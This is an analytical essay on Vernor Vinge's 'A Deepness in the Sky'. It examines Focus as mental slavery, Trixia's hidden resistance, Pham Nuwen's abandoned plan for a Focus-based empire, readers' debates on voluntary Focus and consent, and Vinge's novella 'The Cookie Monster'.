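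The Emergents were also bad at judging surprising results. Novak recalls a Focused physicist who insisted the OnOff star was something like a broken square-wave generator, a device that switches between two levels. The Emergents assumed his reasoning had broken down, although he had also identified the star's peculiar orbit around the galaxy. Readers who know about the Zones tend to think he was right about the generator too. The Emergents couldn't check what the Focused told them and went by what sounded reasonable, so they dismissed his report, which was probably true, while accepting pleasant ones that were slanted.

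Replying to Muir in March 1999, Tony Zbaraschuk blamed Focus itself. He argued that the Emergents might have detected the counterlurk if more of their people had been thinking about the problem and fewer obsessing over it, and that things might have gone very differently if the translators had cared less about communication and more about its implications. Muir was doubtful: "Nobody was looking for it... Certainly I wasn't." Hunter answered that he had been looking for it ever since Underhill spotted the exhaust.

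Readers are not a fair test of what the Emergents could have noticed, because they know that a novelist has planted clues and do not have to find the one suspicious title among decades of intercepted papers. Even so, several missed the secret entirely, and Davis, who understood the title, thought that the Spiders were merely working around codes the humans had broken. Readers' memories also make it hard to count who noticed. In 1999 Walton wrote that she had realized from the sheet of paper that Trixia was really communicating with the Spiders, but in 2011 she remembered being taken "utterly by surprise" by Trixia's contact with them.

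Zbaraschuk's first point still holds up fairly well. Someone with time to wonder why a translator would complain about a lag, or how she knew what went on in a private room, could have become suspicious without guessing the whole secret. Nau had made such people scarce by Focusing so many of the able ones, and he had given the free Qeng Ho good reason to keep their suspicions to themselves. The point about the translators is weaker, because Trixia evidently understood the implications very well. As Elisabeth Carey put it, Trixia formed a plan contrary to her masters' intentions and carried it out while still Focused. Zbaraschuk later conceded that the same number of free people might not have managed it.

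### Obedient but not loyal

Muir described obedience as a secondary Focus that technicians can easily add to the main one. A review in a public library's catalogue goes further and says that the Emergents instil "unswerving loyalty" in the Focused, although it then lists Trixia as a secret member of the resistance. Trixia was certainly obedient, and she translated well all day, every day, but nothing in her specialty required her to share Nau's desire to conquer the Spiders.

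Readers offered different accounts of how she could act against him. Smigrodzki (2002), also replying to Finney, took the epilogue to mean that immersion in the Spiders' language and culture had given her a second personality. In this reading, the Emergents had disabled the first personality's will, but their controls did not reach the second, which cooperated freely with Underhill as a friend. Hibbert thought the Focused had some independence when they could convince themselves that they were in a dream-like state and so not really violating orders. Nickerson suggested that Trixia's way of relating to people had always been closely tied to her gift for translation, so the technicians preserved some of it when they preserved the gift.

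All three fit Trixia's friendships with Spiders and her indifference to Ezr. Smigrodzki's is the best supported, since it comes from the book's own explanation. It also implies that the flaw in Focus is hard to remove, because Trixia can't translate someone well without working out what that person believes, wants and fears. The technicians made her do this for years without a break. A Focused gardener like Ali Lin never has to adopt the point of view of his employer's enemies.

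Trixia's motive can be explained without a second personality. Davis pointed out that anything that threatens the object of a Focused person's obsession is an enemy. Nau had made the Spiders the only thing she cared about, and then planned to start a nuclear war among them.

Finney objected that the Focused do not seem to have the mental scope to keep secrets and run conspiracies. He is probably right about most specialties, but this conspiracy consisted of a translator's work: talking to Spiders, choosing words for their effect on human readers, and finding meanings hidden in pictures. Trixia did not need to understand politics in general, and she did not need to deceive anyone face to face because nobody thought to ask her whom she was talking to.

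By the time an Emergent ship was over Arachna, ready to intervene in the war, Underhill had allies among the Focused who handled the ship's communications. Nau had tried to keep his translators from having opinions about his plans, which also left them with no reason to want the plans to succeed.

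## Pham Nuwen's plan to build an empire on Focus

While Trixia and the Spiders plot against Nau, Pham Nuwen runs a separate conspiracy through the localizers. Trixia wants to protect the Spiders, whereas for much of the novel Pham wants to overthrow the Emergents but keep Focus.

Pham is the hero, and his reason for wanting to use Focus is much better than Nau's. He thinks it could end the collapses that have killed billions of people on one settled world after another.

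### From Canberra to Namqem

Pham, a king's son on medieval Canberra, grew up in the aftermath of such a collapse. In the Usenet discussion that Peterson began, Steve Coltrin quoted Pham's memories from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. At five, Pham sits in the straw of the great hall and watches for adults, because royal children are not supposed to play in the filth. At about sixteen, he sees his first flying machine, a ferry from orbit that lands on his father's parade field.

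Sura Vinh, the Qeng Ho trader who taught Pham to program, took him away from Canberra and later became his lover. Over the following centuries, many of which he slept through, Pham turned scattered trading families into a single culture and started its broadcasts of technical knowledge and common standards. But as Jo Walton notes in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Pham really wanted an empire.

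*Tear Jerker / Zones of Thought*, a page on the fan wiki TV Tropes, describes how Pham tried to unite the Qeng Ho in a true interstellar civilisation. He called together representatives of every Qeng Ho dynasty, a meeting that took centuries to arrange. They gathered at Namqem, a rich and crowded solar system on the point of collapse, and he used the assembled fleets to rescue it. He then asked the families to unite, but they voted against him. Sura had persuaded them behind his back because she had always believed the plan would fail and destroy the Qeng Ho. She put Pham and his supporters on ships that would scatter them across human space, so that he could never try again.

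When Captain Park finds him on Triland long afterwards, Pham is "aged and broken", in Brown's words. Park persuades him to join the expedition by describing the mysteries of the OnOff star and the fleet, whose flagship is named the *Pham Nuwen*.

### How a successful civilisation collapses

In a 1999 interview with Prometheus, the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, Vinge said he wanted Namqem to show how things could go wrong for reasonable, highly educated people with thousands of years of history to learn from. He therefore ruled out an invasion or a natural disaster.

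Namqem's automation gets slightly better every decade, and its government and businesses use each improvement to cut waste, including spare capacity. A habitat that keeps thirty days' worth of spare parts hardly notices if deliveries stop for ten days. If it saves money by keeping only five days' worth, the same interruption shuts it down for five days, and its customers may then run out as well. The people of Namqem understand this danger, which the novel describes as "the complexity of your own successes would eventually get you", but they always have a good reason to trim the margins again.

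Vinge told Prometheus that Namqem was probably also ossifying, as interest groups used their freedom to win special rules for themselves. He was thinking of the economist Mancur Olson, though he couldn't remember the name. In the mailing-list post *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, Hal Finney (1999) put more weight on software. He thought the bugs in Namqem's overcomplicated protocols were bringing the whole system to a halt.

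Either way, the results are terrible. In the same discussion, Mike Lorrey pointed out that many people in such a system live in orbiting colonies or on airless moons, where they suffocate or starve if the machines that supply all their air, water and food stop. According to Finney's earlier post, *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, people on Earth have wiped themselves out four times, and people from elsewhere have resettled it each time.

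The Qeng Ho can help the survivors, but they don't know how to prevent the next collapse. Vinge was willing to believe that Pham had saved a few billion people at Namqem. But he added that if Pham had done it perfectly, as though nothing had happened, Namqem would be heading for the same disaster again. He called this "a very discouraging conclusion".

Vinge returned to the cycle in his 2007 talk on futures without a singularity, calling it the "Wheel of Time". In this scenario, natural disasters and our own technology sooner or later bring civilisation down, however well people plan, and then it recovers and falls again. He drew a graph of technology against population in which history moves in loops. He said nobody knows how deep the falls would be or how long recovery would take, but the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth. He listed his own novel among the few works that had speculated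 about these questions. He also described a "Golden Age", in which a peaceful humanity has thousands of years to put its affairs in order, but he found the Wheel much more plausible.

Pham's plan is meant for civilisations like Namqem, which do nearly everything right and still collapse. The Wheel also includes collapses with other causes. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end a civilisation too, and better management of complexity would not stop an asteroid.

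### The argument for Focus

Focus looks to Pham like what he lacked at Namqem. Kara.Reviews calls it "a nigh-irresistible lure" for him. His reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Advanced civilisations collapse because they become too complex for unaided people to manage.
2. Artificial intelligence might manage them, but it is a Failed Dream.
3. Focus can supply the attention that ordinary people cannot sustain.
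4. With Focus, the Qeng Ho could build an empire that lasts, and it would spare billions of people.
5. The lives of some Focused specialists are therefore a price worth paying.

Some invented figures show how strong the case for the plan is. Suppose that a solar system has five billion people and that a collapse kills half of them every thousand years, an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. If 100,000 Focused specialists could prevent the collapses, each of them would save 25 people a year. Anyone who rejects the plan purely on the numbers has to show that these figures are wrong by a very large factor. Finney suggested a further harm, that after a few collapses people might become fatalistic and give up on long projects.

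Focus might also help Pham rule across interstellar distances. An emperor who sends a question to a governor fifty light-years away waits a century for the answer. He can hardly rule by giving orders, so he needs officials who will still want the same thing hundreds of years later. Focused officials seem not to grow ambitious, fall in love or change their minds, as ordinary ones do. But some of the Focused translators are already conspiring against their owners, and Pham has no way of knowing it.

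In 2003 Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that interstellar empires now seemed likely to belong to a post-human era. Pham knows nothing of minds greater than human, so he has to look for a way to run one with people.

### Would more attention have saved Namqem?

Outside fiction, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter has made a serious case that complexity destroys societies. Butterick explains in *The collapse of complex societies* that Tainter starts from the fact that complexity takes resources to maintain. A society adds offices, rules and specialists to solve its problems. The early additions bring benefits worth many times the resources they use, but later ones bring less and less, until the society is devoting a large share of its resources to additions that barely help.

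This supports Pham's belief that complexity is dangerous, but it weakens his case for Focus as the cure. If Focus made attention plentiful, a society could manage more complexity before the returns dwindled again. Something similar had already happened at Namqem, where automation improved every decade but the margins of safety still shrank, because people used each improvement to run things closer to the limit. Nothing suggests that they would have used a supply of tireless specialists differently.

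The economist Robin Hanson, who also took part in the mailing-list discussion, asked why a solar system couldn't protect itself by dividing into thousands of places with only weak ties between them. The Qeng Ho's stars are linked in this way, and their civilisations don't all collapse at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI, answered that where communication is fast, more efficient organisations will outcompete loose ones. For example, a city that keeps large reserves loses business to one that doesn't.

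If he is right, the people of Namqem lacked restraint more than attention. They could see the danger, but anyone who acted alone would have lost out. A ruler could force everybody to keep reserves, but then the empire's authority would be the main safeguard, and Focus would only help to enforce its orders.

(A commenter on Reactor, Del, doubted that the process happens at all. In his view, competing interest groups always create new slack in a society while they are squeezing out the kind they care about.)

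Focus would help with old software. Bret Trinli expected the rewrite to take a century, but a thousand Focused programmers could finish it in about 31 years if they kept the hours of Muir's tireless guard. They would also be much less likely to overlook something because they were tired, and fewer hidden faults would mean fewer disasters.

But deciding how much spare capacity a civilisation should keep is not a problem of that kind. Engineers Focused on a power grid would keep making it more efficient, which is how Namqem got into trouble, while engineers Focused on safety would presumably keep demanding larger reserves long after people had begun to go without other things. Someone has to weigh the two demands, and Pham could not count on finding another Reynolt, so his empire would still depend on free people for judgement, however much work the Focused did.

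### Would the empire last?

In a 1999 review of *A Deepness in the Sky* for the Libertarian Futurist Society, William Stoddard argued that a central government able to prevent collapse is one of the Failed Dreams, because centralisation helps destroy high civilisations. Wei Dai, a computer engineer in the mailing-list discussion, went further and took Vinge's central assumption to be that no stable form of social organisation is possible in the Slow Zone, or at least none that people there could discover.

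Lorrey found two causes of collapse in the book. Some civilisations fall when a government develops total surveillance, and those that avoid this eventually fall because their software becomes too complex. Pham wants to prevent the software failures with Focus, which makes total surveillance easier than ever, as Nau has already shown. The Emergents also offer little evidence that Focus makes a society stable, since they rule three planets and have not done so for very long. A bad enough breakdown would also leave the empire without the scanners that Focus depends on, just when it needed Focus most.

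Tying many worlds together carries a further danger, which is that they may all collapse at once. Suppose that ten solar systems each spend a tenth of the time in ruins, independently of one another. All ten will be in ruins at once only one ten-billionth of the time, so there is nearly always someone left to help. Now suppose that an empire halves the time each system spends in ruins but links them so closely that they fall together. People are better off on average, but for a twentieth of the time nobody is left to resettle a dead world, as others have resettled Earth four times.

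The speed of light would keep an empire from linking its worlds so closely, as Pham could reply, but it would also make it hard for an emperor to protect a planet from itself. He might hear about its shrinking reserves fifty years late, and his reply would take another fifty. Local agents could act sooner, but they would face the same pressures as everyone else there, and the emperor could not quickly correct their mistakes. Tighter imperial control over each planet's choices would also make it more likely that all the planets make the same mistake.

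Vinge preferred nearly the opposite remedy. In his 2007 talk he complained that humanity has only one history to learn from. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, and eventually around other stars, so that thousands of societies with separate histories could exchange their experience by radio. He compared this to the Framingham study, which followed the health of thousands of residents of a Massachusetts town for decades and taught doctors much of what they know about the risks of heart disease, more than anyone could learn from his own life. The Qeng Ho's broadcasts already provide something similar, and an empire that made every world live the same way would remove the differences that make such comparisons useful.

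Vinge was not confident that free societies would last either. He told Prometheus that without further technical progress, even a very pleasant society might be hard to sustain forever, but "a tyranny's hard to sustain too". He still thought that a society as libertarian as possible had the best chance of being both pleasant and stable.

### Ezr's refusal

Pham cannot defeat Nau without help from Ezr Vinh. So many senior Qeng Ho are dead or Focused that Ezr has become Fleet Manager. As the only official link between the captives and the Emergents, he has to work with the people who enslaved Trixia. He is close to despair. When Pham offers him a part in a revolt, Ezr sees a chance to redeem himself and take revenge.

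Then Ezr realises what Pham means to do with Focus after they win. Ezr wants to overthrow the Emergents because of what they did to people like Trixia, and Pham intends to go on doing the same thing. Ezr confronts him, and for a time it looks as though the conspiracy may break up. But by now Pham has learned much more about what Focus does and about its victims. He admits that it does too much harm to justify his plan, and the two men agree to continue the plot and not to keep Focus afterwards.

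Several considerations bear on his decision, and they don't all count against the same part of his argument.

At first Pham mainly sees what the Focused can do. He can know that Focus is slavery and still think of the harm as a number of workers. That becomes harder, and his estimate of the harm changes, once he learns what those workers were like before and how little of their former selves they may recover.

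To sustain an empire, Pham would also have to use people like Trixia in every generation and defeat everyone who felt as Ezr does. He cannot despise Ezr, who is a decent young man of Sura's family. This is the second time that a Vinh has stood in the way of Pham's empire.

Carrying out the plan would also make Pham more like Nau. Nau admires the Pham Nuwen of legend and sees himself as the same sort of man, without realising that the old fool Trinli is his hero. Pham would have a nobler purpose, but he too would be ruling through Focused slaves and deceiving the people who trusted him. According to Kara.Reviews, the difference between the two men is that Pham knows when to give up his dreams.

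### Refuted, or only refused?

None of this proves that the plan would have failed. What Pham learns about the victims means the plan would do more harm than he had thought, but in the invented example each victim saves 25 people a year. A defender of the plan could say that Pham has let his feelings for a few people he knows outweigh billions he will never meet. Doubts about whether the plan would work are not enough to reject it either, because even with a one-in-eight chance of success, each Focused specialist would save about three people a year on average.

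The stronger objection is that the empire might make things worse. If it could bring down many worlds at once, or make a recoverable collapse permanent, it might cause greater losses than it could prevent. Sura made a similar objection at Namqem when she said that unification would destroy the Qeng Ho, who help fallen worlds recover. Focus doesn't resolve her objection. So the novel contains good material for refuting the plan, but most of it comes from Namqem, and Pham gives up the plan because he won't accept what it requires.

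A 2016 review on the blog mdvannorman treats Pham's struggle as the main moral conflict of the book. It argues that anyone who accepts freedom must also accept that civilisations may fall, but adds that history has proved that force cannot maintain them for long. If that is true, Pham gives up nothing of value, and it is hard to see why he finds the choice so difficult. His refusal is impressive only because he believes the empire might have worked. He has spent centuries on it, and he gives it up without having found another way to prevent a collapse like Namqem's.

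### The wrong direction

Pham had meant to spread Focus through human space, but after the revolt he promises to free every Focused person on the Emergents' three planets, whose rulers depend on Focus. He will be away for more than two centuries, and he may not survive.

Pham still hopes for something better than the cycle. If he succeeds, he plans to travel to the centre of the galaxy. The OnOff star came from that direction and brought antigravity material, huge diamonds and other signs of a technology far beyond anything humans have. He reasons that whoever made these things must live where the star came from.

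Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know that Pham has the direction backwards, because true AI is possible only farther from the core. The star probably began its journey far out in the Transcend and has since passed through the mindless region around the core. Focus seemed necessary only because everyone Pham had ever heard of lived where true AI is impossible. The outer Zones are dangerous, and the earlier novel is about a malevolent superhuman power that arises there, but their inhabitants can get translations without enslaving linguists.

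In Reactor's essay on the book, Walton compares Pham to the Black hero of the film *Far From Heaven*, set in segregated 1950s America. At the end of the film, the hero leaves the white woman he loves and takes a train south from Connecticut. Walton wanted him to cross the platform and go to Montreal, where he could have married her. A commenter, JoeBob, objected that Pham only announces a plan and will have two centuries to learn better.

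The earlier novel suggests that he doesn't. In it, Pham remembers joining the captain of the *Wild Goose*, who was even crazier than Pham, was sure that a high-technology civilisation must exist somewhere, and bet everything on finding it. Pham reaches the Beyond only because a ship from there finds what is left of him and one of the Transcend's godlike minds puts him back together. Peterson complained that this Pham, who calls himself the "yo-yo of the Fleet" and claims to be only 67, could not be the legendary founder of the Qeng Ho. Lydia Nickerson replied that Pham might well see failure where everyone else saw triumph, and his memory is damaged by then in any case.

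## Would anyone choose Focus? The readers' debate since 1999

Pham gives up Focus because of what it does to people who never agreed to it. He never meets a volunteer. Trixia comes closest when she asks to stay partly Focused, but by then she has spent decades under Focus.

On 9 March 1999 Muir asked other readers on Usenet whether Focus had to be slavery. He knew researchers, programmers and artists who he thought would spend a year or two in Focus if they had a decent chance of coming out intact. He thought a handful might even accept it for life to serve some greater good.

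He did not think anyone could suppress the technology. Three planets already depended on it, and any business or country that used it would quickly outcompete those that did not. So he proposed to develop a vaccine against mindrot and distribute it first, to prevent another society like the Emergents'. People could then begin to use Focus carefully on volunteers who had not taken the vaccine.

Muir really wanted a version of Focus with adjustable strength that anyone could reverse quickly and safely. He would take half a dose over a weekend and finish a term paper or two. Matthew Hunter warned him that even a 0.1 per cent chance of the dose not wearing off would soon add up. Someone who took that risk every weekend for ten years would have about a 41 per cent chance of getting stuck.

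It is also unclear what the weekend user would focus on. In a comment on Jo Walton's 2008 essay for Reactor, a reader signing as Vicki compared self-administered Focus to stimulants, which some people take for energy and single-mindedness. She had read about a man who enjoyed amphetamines and always ended up furiously cleaning his house, though that wasn't why he took them.

### Who would sign up?

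Hardly anyone in the discussion doubted that people would volunteer. Wim Lewis pointed out that people in Seattle, where he lived, would sign on to an Alaskan fishing boat for six months of gruelling, dangerous work. They would lose their social life during a year in Focus, but it would pay well and they would have little chance to spend the money.

Muir imagined Microsoft offering new computer science graduates half a million dollars each to spend two years under Focus, debugging Windows. He assumed a 1 per cent chance of madness or death and a 5 per cent chance of memory loss or a major change of personality, and asked how many 22-year-olds would accept. Many probably would, despite the risks. Lydia Nickerson objected that he had made the figures up and had left out a likely kind of damage, in which someone comes out sane but can no longer do the work. She added that the few characters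 readers see released from Focus are not a fair sample.

Lewis also suggested using Focus as psychiatry. If a technician can create an obsession, perhaps he can remove one, or treat trauma or poor impulse control. This seems the most defensible use anyone in the thread proposed, because it benefits the patient and aims to give her more control over her own mind. But the Emergents practise reducing a person to a single interest, and it would take a different skill to remove one obsession while leaving her other interests intact.

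Mary Kuhner doubted that the volunteers would be altruists. She had pursued the title of chess master in her teens and twenties, and remembered it as a passion that pushed everything else out of her life. She saw nothing selfless in it, except that she was less aware of herself while concentrating. She expected Focus to attract people who were already driven and saw it as the ultimate expression of their drive.

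Muir replied that the motives of Focused people did not matter, because whoever tuned them could choose a good goal, such as finding a vaccine for HIV, and the people it saved would not care about the researcher's character. Kuhner answered that the quickest way to find such a vaccine would be to ignore informed consent and the rule against infecting people to test it. Muir then suggested adding a second Focused person, who would specialize in ethics and carry a club. This alarmed a participant signing as Thomas, who thought that only deadly force would stop such a person from doing what she believed was right, and that Focus would not prevent her from being wrong.

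All the altruism in this scheme therefore has to come from whoever sets the goal and supervises the methods. Hunter had already argued that Focused volunteers could not be devoted to the common good, because they could not see far enough outside their specialty to recognise it. They would instead be devoted to the goals of the person giving them orders.

A family's need for money could also put pressure on people to accept Focus. Tony Zbaraschuk thought some people might accept it to guarantee their families a good living, and Nancy Lebovitz imagined a society that expected every family to have one or two children Focused for income. In seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Italy, some poor parents similarly had musical sons castrated before puberty in the hope that they would make a fortune as singers, though most of the boys never did. Even if Lebovitz's society waited until the children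 were adults and asked each of them to sign a consent form, a daughter who knew that her brothers' education depended on her signature might fully understand the form and still feel unable to refuse.

### Would the users of Focus win?

Much of Muir's case rests on the claim that those who use Focus will beat those who abstain. Zbaraschuk thought the users might win only until they stagnated for lack of new ideas. He also wondered whether Focus was more productive in the long run, given the casualties from runaway infections and neglect.

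Nickerson criticised the economics of Focus because she thought that each Focused person would need roughly one ordinary person to keep them healthy. The tireless guard whom Muir imagined works 5,840 hours a year. That is about 60 per cent more than the 3,600 hours that he and his carer would work between them as ordinary full-time employees. If he needed two carers, the three of them could work 5,400 hours as ordinary employees, and the advantage would fall to about 8 per cent. An employer would also have to pay for scanners, technicians, rehabilitation and compensation. Hours are a crude measure, since an hour of perfect attention may be worth several ordinary ones, but the calculation supports her conclusion that Focus is efficient mainly for people who place little value on other humans.

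A Focused person forgets to eat, and Kuhner suspected that a society of such people might also develop obsessions that interfered with its basic needs, each building on the last. She then thought of a counterexample in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where a malevolent power called the Blight controls the minds of others and is perfectly stable.

Muir's answer to most of this was to keep Focus rare and the terms short. With only a handful of people Focused at any time, a country would still have plenty of free minds to supply new ideas. Hunter said that this would also reduce the benefits. A worse difficulty is that competitors will not leave Focus rare if it gives a decisive advantage, and if it doesn't, there is much less reason to take the risk. Muir's own premise was that once one group adopted Focus, its competitors would probably have to follow, and from this Hunter concluded that a small number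 of Focused people was "an inherently unstable situation".

### When everyone else has volunteered

In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Walton recalled that many people in the online discussions said they would absolutely use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. She objected that it would still become a tool of repression. People would start using it to do better work, and eventually employers would hire only those prepared to use it "voluntarily".

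This can happen without a wicked employer. Suppose two equally good applicants want a job worth 10. For either of them, the risk and lost time of taking Focus amount to a loss of 4. An applicant who takes Focus always beats one who doesn't, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance.

| | The other abstains | The other takes Focus |
|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 5 | 0 |
| You take Focus | 10 − 4 = 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

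You do better by taking Focus whether the other applicant abstains (6 rather than 5) or takes it (1 rather than 0). The other applicant reasons the same way, so both make the sensible choice and take Focus without being forced. Each then expects 1, when both could have had 5 by abstaining.

This result depends on several assumptions, including that the loser gets nothing. Suppose instead that the loser can get another job worth 3, which doesn't require Focus. If both applicants refuse Focus, each now expects 6.5. An applicant who takes it alone gets 6, so neither gains by taking it first. If one has already taken it, the other gets 3 by taking the other job and expects only 2.5 by taking Focus too. Any alternative worth more than 2 makes refusing Focus the better choice in both cases. Walton's slide is therefore most likely where people are desperate for one particular job, or where every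 employer demands Focus.

The example also leaves out any benefit of Focus beyond beating the other applicant. Muir argued that the Focused would do more and better work, which might make the job pay more. But the job would have to be worth more than 18 to a Focused worker for both applicants to be better off than if neither had taken Focus, and an employer who can choose between two Focused applicants has little reason to pay that much. The cost of 4 is also an assumption, and applicants who underestimate the risk will volunteer even when the true cost is far higher.

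The pattern changes when ten applicants compete for the original job. Two would take Focus and expect 1 each. A third would lose by joining them, since a one-in-three chance of the job is worth less than 4. The other eight would remain free and have no chance of being hired.

A penalty of more than 1 for taking Focus makes abstaining the better choice for an applicant in both columns, and if the rule works, nobody is ever penalized. But that penalty is enough only if the authorities catch every offender. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than 10, which is more than the job is worth.

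Nickerson's remedy was to vaccinate everybody, including volunteers. In the example, neither applicant could then choose Focus, so both would get their 5 without having to trust each other. Muir's plan to leave willing people unvaccinated would work less well, because an employer who wanted Focused staff would have a reason to prefer applicants who had refused the vaccine, and people would start refusing it to get jobs.

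Nations face the same problem, but have no government above them to impose a penalty. In *'Focus'*, an online debate among another group of readers, a participant called toadspittle predicted a "brain gap" in place of the Cold War's missile gap. Governments might sign treaties against Focus and then check every scientific breakthrough for signs of cheating. Cheating would be hard to detect, since a country that kept to the treaty could also make breakthroughs.

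### Who lets the volunteers out?

Hunter thought voluntary Focus had the same defect as a legally binding slavery contract, which is that the person who signs it cannot enforce the terms. A volunteer might agree to one year and decent treatment, but once Focused, he would be at the mercy of his handlers. Hunter imagined them offering to release him, hearing him say he had to finish his work, and handing him a renewal form.

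Muir sketched a law to deal with this:

- Nobody could be Focused for more than two years, and the institution that did the Focusing would have to reverse it.
- Volunteers would have to give informed consent, see a counsellor and wait through a cooling-off period.
- A guardian, ideally a spouse or relative, would take legal responsibility for each of them.
- The Focused would count as legally incompetent, so they could not marry or sign contracts.

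The last provision rules out Hunter's renewal form, because the signature would be worthless. The guardian's signature might still count, but in the sort of family Lebovitz described, the guardian would be living on the money.

Muir also worried about who should pay when things went wrong. His example was a Focused programmer who is supposed to debug air traffic control software and decides that the best way is to shut the system down. He wanted the hospital to bear most of the liability, so that huge insurance premiums would keep Focus expensive and reserve it for important work. He would also train only a few technicians, pay them extremely well and have them watched for the rest of their lives.

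Nickerson pointed out that he had described laws but not how they would be enforced. Smoking cannabis was illegal throughout the United States at the time, and she thought the law had hardly affected how much people smoked. Making legal Focus expensive would also make illegal Focus more profitable.

A participant signing as Samael expected the market to limit abuse, since employers who mistreated the Focused would soon run out of volunteers. That works on fishing boats, because the crew come home and tell people which captains to avoid. But a contented Focused worker doesn't complain, and one whose employer never releases him doesn't come home, so his relatives or an inspector would have to report the abuse.

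Laura Burchard proposed the most practical defence against abuse. She wanted people to research release from Focus until it became simple. Anyone who kept Focused slaves would then risk having rebels free them all at once, leaving him to face a crowd of angry enemies who knew his system well. Her plan doesn't depend on an honest government, but it does require someone who isn't Focused or enslaved to reach the slaves. Elisabeth Carey thought even an otherwise free society would have no effective way to prevent abuse.

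### Agreeing to a state you will not want to leave

Even an honest employer would have a problem when the two years were up. A participant called Polycarp noted in *'Focus'* that the Focused don't want to be released, because wanting to continue is part of the condition. So a volunteer has to agree to a state in which she can no longer change her mind.

Philosophers have long disagreed about such bargains. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom cannot require that people be free to give up their freedom. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. Hunter's view fell between the two: he accepted that people could in principle give away their free will, preferably with some provision for changing their minds, but thought Focus could never be an ethical way to do it. Nickerson said she knew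 people who would like to be loving slaves, but she cared about whether the slave could opt out, which a Focused slave cannot even wish to do.

Andrew Plotkin objected that school, college, the army and a first job also change people deeply and unpredictably. Hunter replied that a student can drop out and a spouse can divorce, and Plotkin conceded this. The army is a harder case because a soldier can't simply resign, but he can still regret enlisting, complain and count the days until he leaves.

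General anaesthesia comes closer to Focus. A patient agrees to a state in which she can't withdraw her consent, or want to, and hardly anybody thinks this wrong. Consent can therefore cover such a state, at least for a few hours. It helps that the operation is for her own good, that she will wake up unless somebody keeps her under, and that the surgeon gains nothing by making it last. By contrast, Focus as the Emergents practise it serves whoever owns the work, continues until a skilled technician reverses it, and profits an employer with every extra month.

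A volunteer could try to protect herself by leaving instructions to release her on a certain date whatever she says at the time, much as Odysseus told his crew to keep him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. The crew should follow his earlier orders over his later ones, because the song has impaired his judgment and will soon be over. The case for following the volunteer's instructions is just as clear if she comes out of Focus unchanged after a year. Trixia's case is harder because she could lose the life she has had during her decades in Focus.

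Many readers make reversibility the main condition, but a technician might be able to stop the infection safely without restoring the person who went in. Hunter argued that years of experience in an altered state would change someone even if the chemistry left no trace. Nickerson compared Focus to a year in jail, from which people return with fewer friends and rusty social skills, but thought Focus was worse because the Focused don't deal with their feelings as they go along. Muir agreed that people coming out of Focus would need strong support, perhaps from an institution. Hunter imagined the institution telling them, "here, these are your new friends..." A reversal that erased everything would avoid some of these problems, but the volunteer would also lose whatever she had learned, leaving her only the money in exchange for two years of her life.

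Reversibility still limits the damage from a mistake, and it makes Burchard's defence possible. But it helps a particular volunteer only if someone else decides to reverse the Focus at the right time.

People would also find it hard to know what they were agreeing to. Muir thought informed consent would be easy, since anyone who asked could see horrible examples from three planets. Nickerson, who had worked in bone marrow transplantation, was less hopeful. She did not object to patients gambling on a 5 per cent chance of survival if they understood it. But too many thought that God's love or their own emotional strength exempted them from the odds, or never thought about how they would probably die. She expected people to look at the Emergents and likewise assume that their own society was wiser and kinder and would manage Focus better.

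The reader who began *'Focus'* proposed a lottery to get around the shortage of suitable volunteers. Specialised universities would teach for free, and a random 1 per cent of their graduates would be Focused. Students would know the risk when they enrolled, but they would have agreed only to a small chance of Focus in exchange for an education, and the unlucky ones might be horrified when they were chosen. The authorities would then have to use force, as Pham would have had to for his empire.

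### Focus without slavery

Several participants in that debate thought Focus was fine for volunteers but slavery for everyone else. The novel makes this view hard to judge because it nearly always shows Focus and slavery together. Vinge told Prometheus that the Emergents' society was based on "the antithesis of everything that is libertarian". They infect people by treachery, own them, neglect them and use them up. All of that would be wrong even if they controlled people with hypnosis or a whip instead of Focus.

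Nickerson thought Focus was intrinsically evil even without all of that, for a well-paid volunteer with good carers and a reliable release date, because it takes away a human being's free will. She admitted that her principles might oblige her to permit it for someone with a sound mind, good support and a carefully vetted employer, though it might still sicken her.

Part of what remains concerns other people. Another adult could feed the child whom Muir's Focused mother would leave to starve, but couldn't give the child its mother's affection. Her consent to Focus doesn't cover the child. Kuhner may have had something like this in mind when she wouldn't say whether Focus would have tempted her in a different life, "without family".

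For a volunteer with no dependants, the remaining objection is that she cannot reconsider. Zbaraschuk asked about intermediate versions, in which people would be mostly obsessed but could still notice the outside world, and David Jones wondered whether Trixia's final state showed that people could concentrate better without losing their free will. If a volunteer could hear the child crying and decide to stop work, most of the objections to Focus itself would disappear, though Walton's objection about employers would remain. The employer would also get less for his money. Muir's guard was valuable because he would never look away from his screens, and a guard who was free to look away would sometimes do so.

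## Focused people compared with AI systems

An employer could also get a guard who never looks away without using mindrot. Each time the guard begins to tire, the employer can replace him with a copy of him as he was at the start of his shift. Vinge explored this idea in "The Cookie Monster", a novella that *Analog* published in October 2003 and that won a Hugo Award the next year.

Dixie Mae Leigh is on her first day in customer support at Lotsatech when she receives an insulting email. Furious, she sets out with a colleague to find the sender, following clues in the message's header. They meet Ellen, a computer science graduate student, and then a second Ellen in another building.

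Everyone they meet is a simulation of a real person. A professor named Gerry Reich runs the simulations at high speed and gets rich on what they discover. He resets his workers every day so that he doesn't have to simulate their homes and evenings. In an underground laboratory, Dixie Mae and the Ellens find two researchers and a hidden file, the "cookie" of the title, which carries messages from each run to the next. Dixie Mae wrote the email herself in an earlier run. She made it as offensive to herself as she could, so that every later Dixie Mae would be angry enough to come looking. She can't end the cycle, which has gone on for centuries of simulated time, but she can help pass on a little more information to the people who will repeat it.

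### What copying changes

Nobody in *A Deepness in the Sky* can copy a mind, but the idea ought to appeal to a society whose attempts at AI all failed because of complexity. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it, if he understands the language it is written in. Copying a brain would get around the complexity of the mind in the same way.

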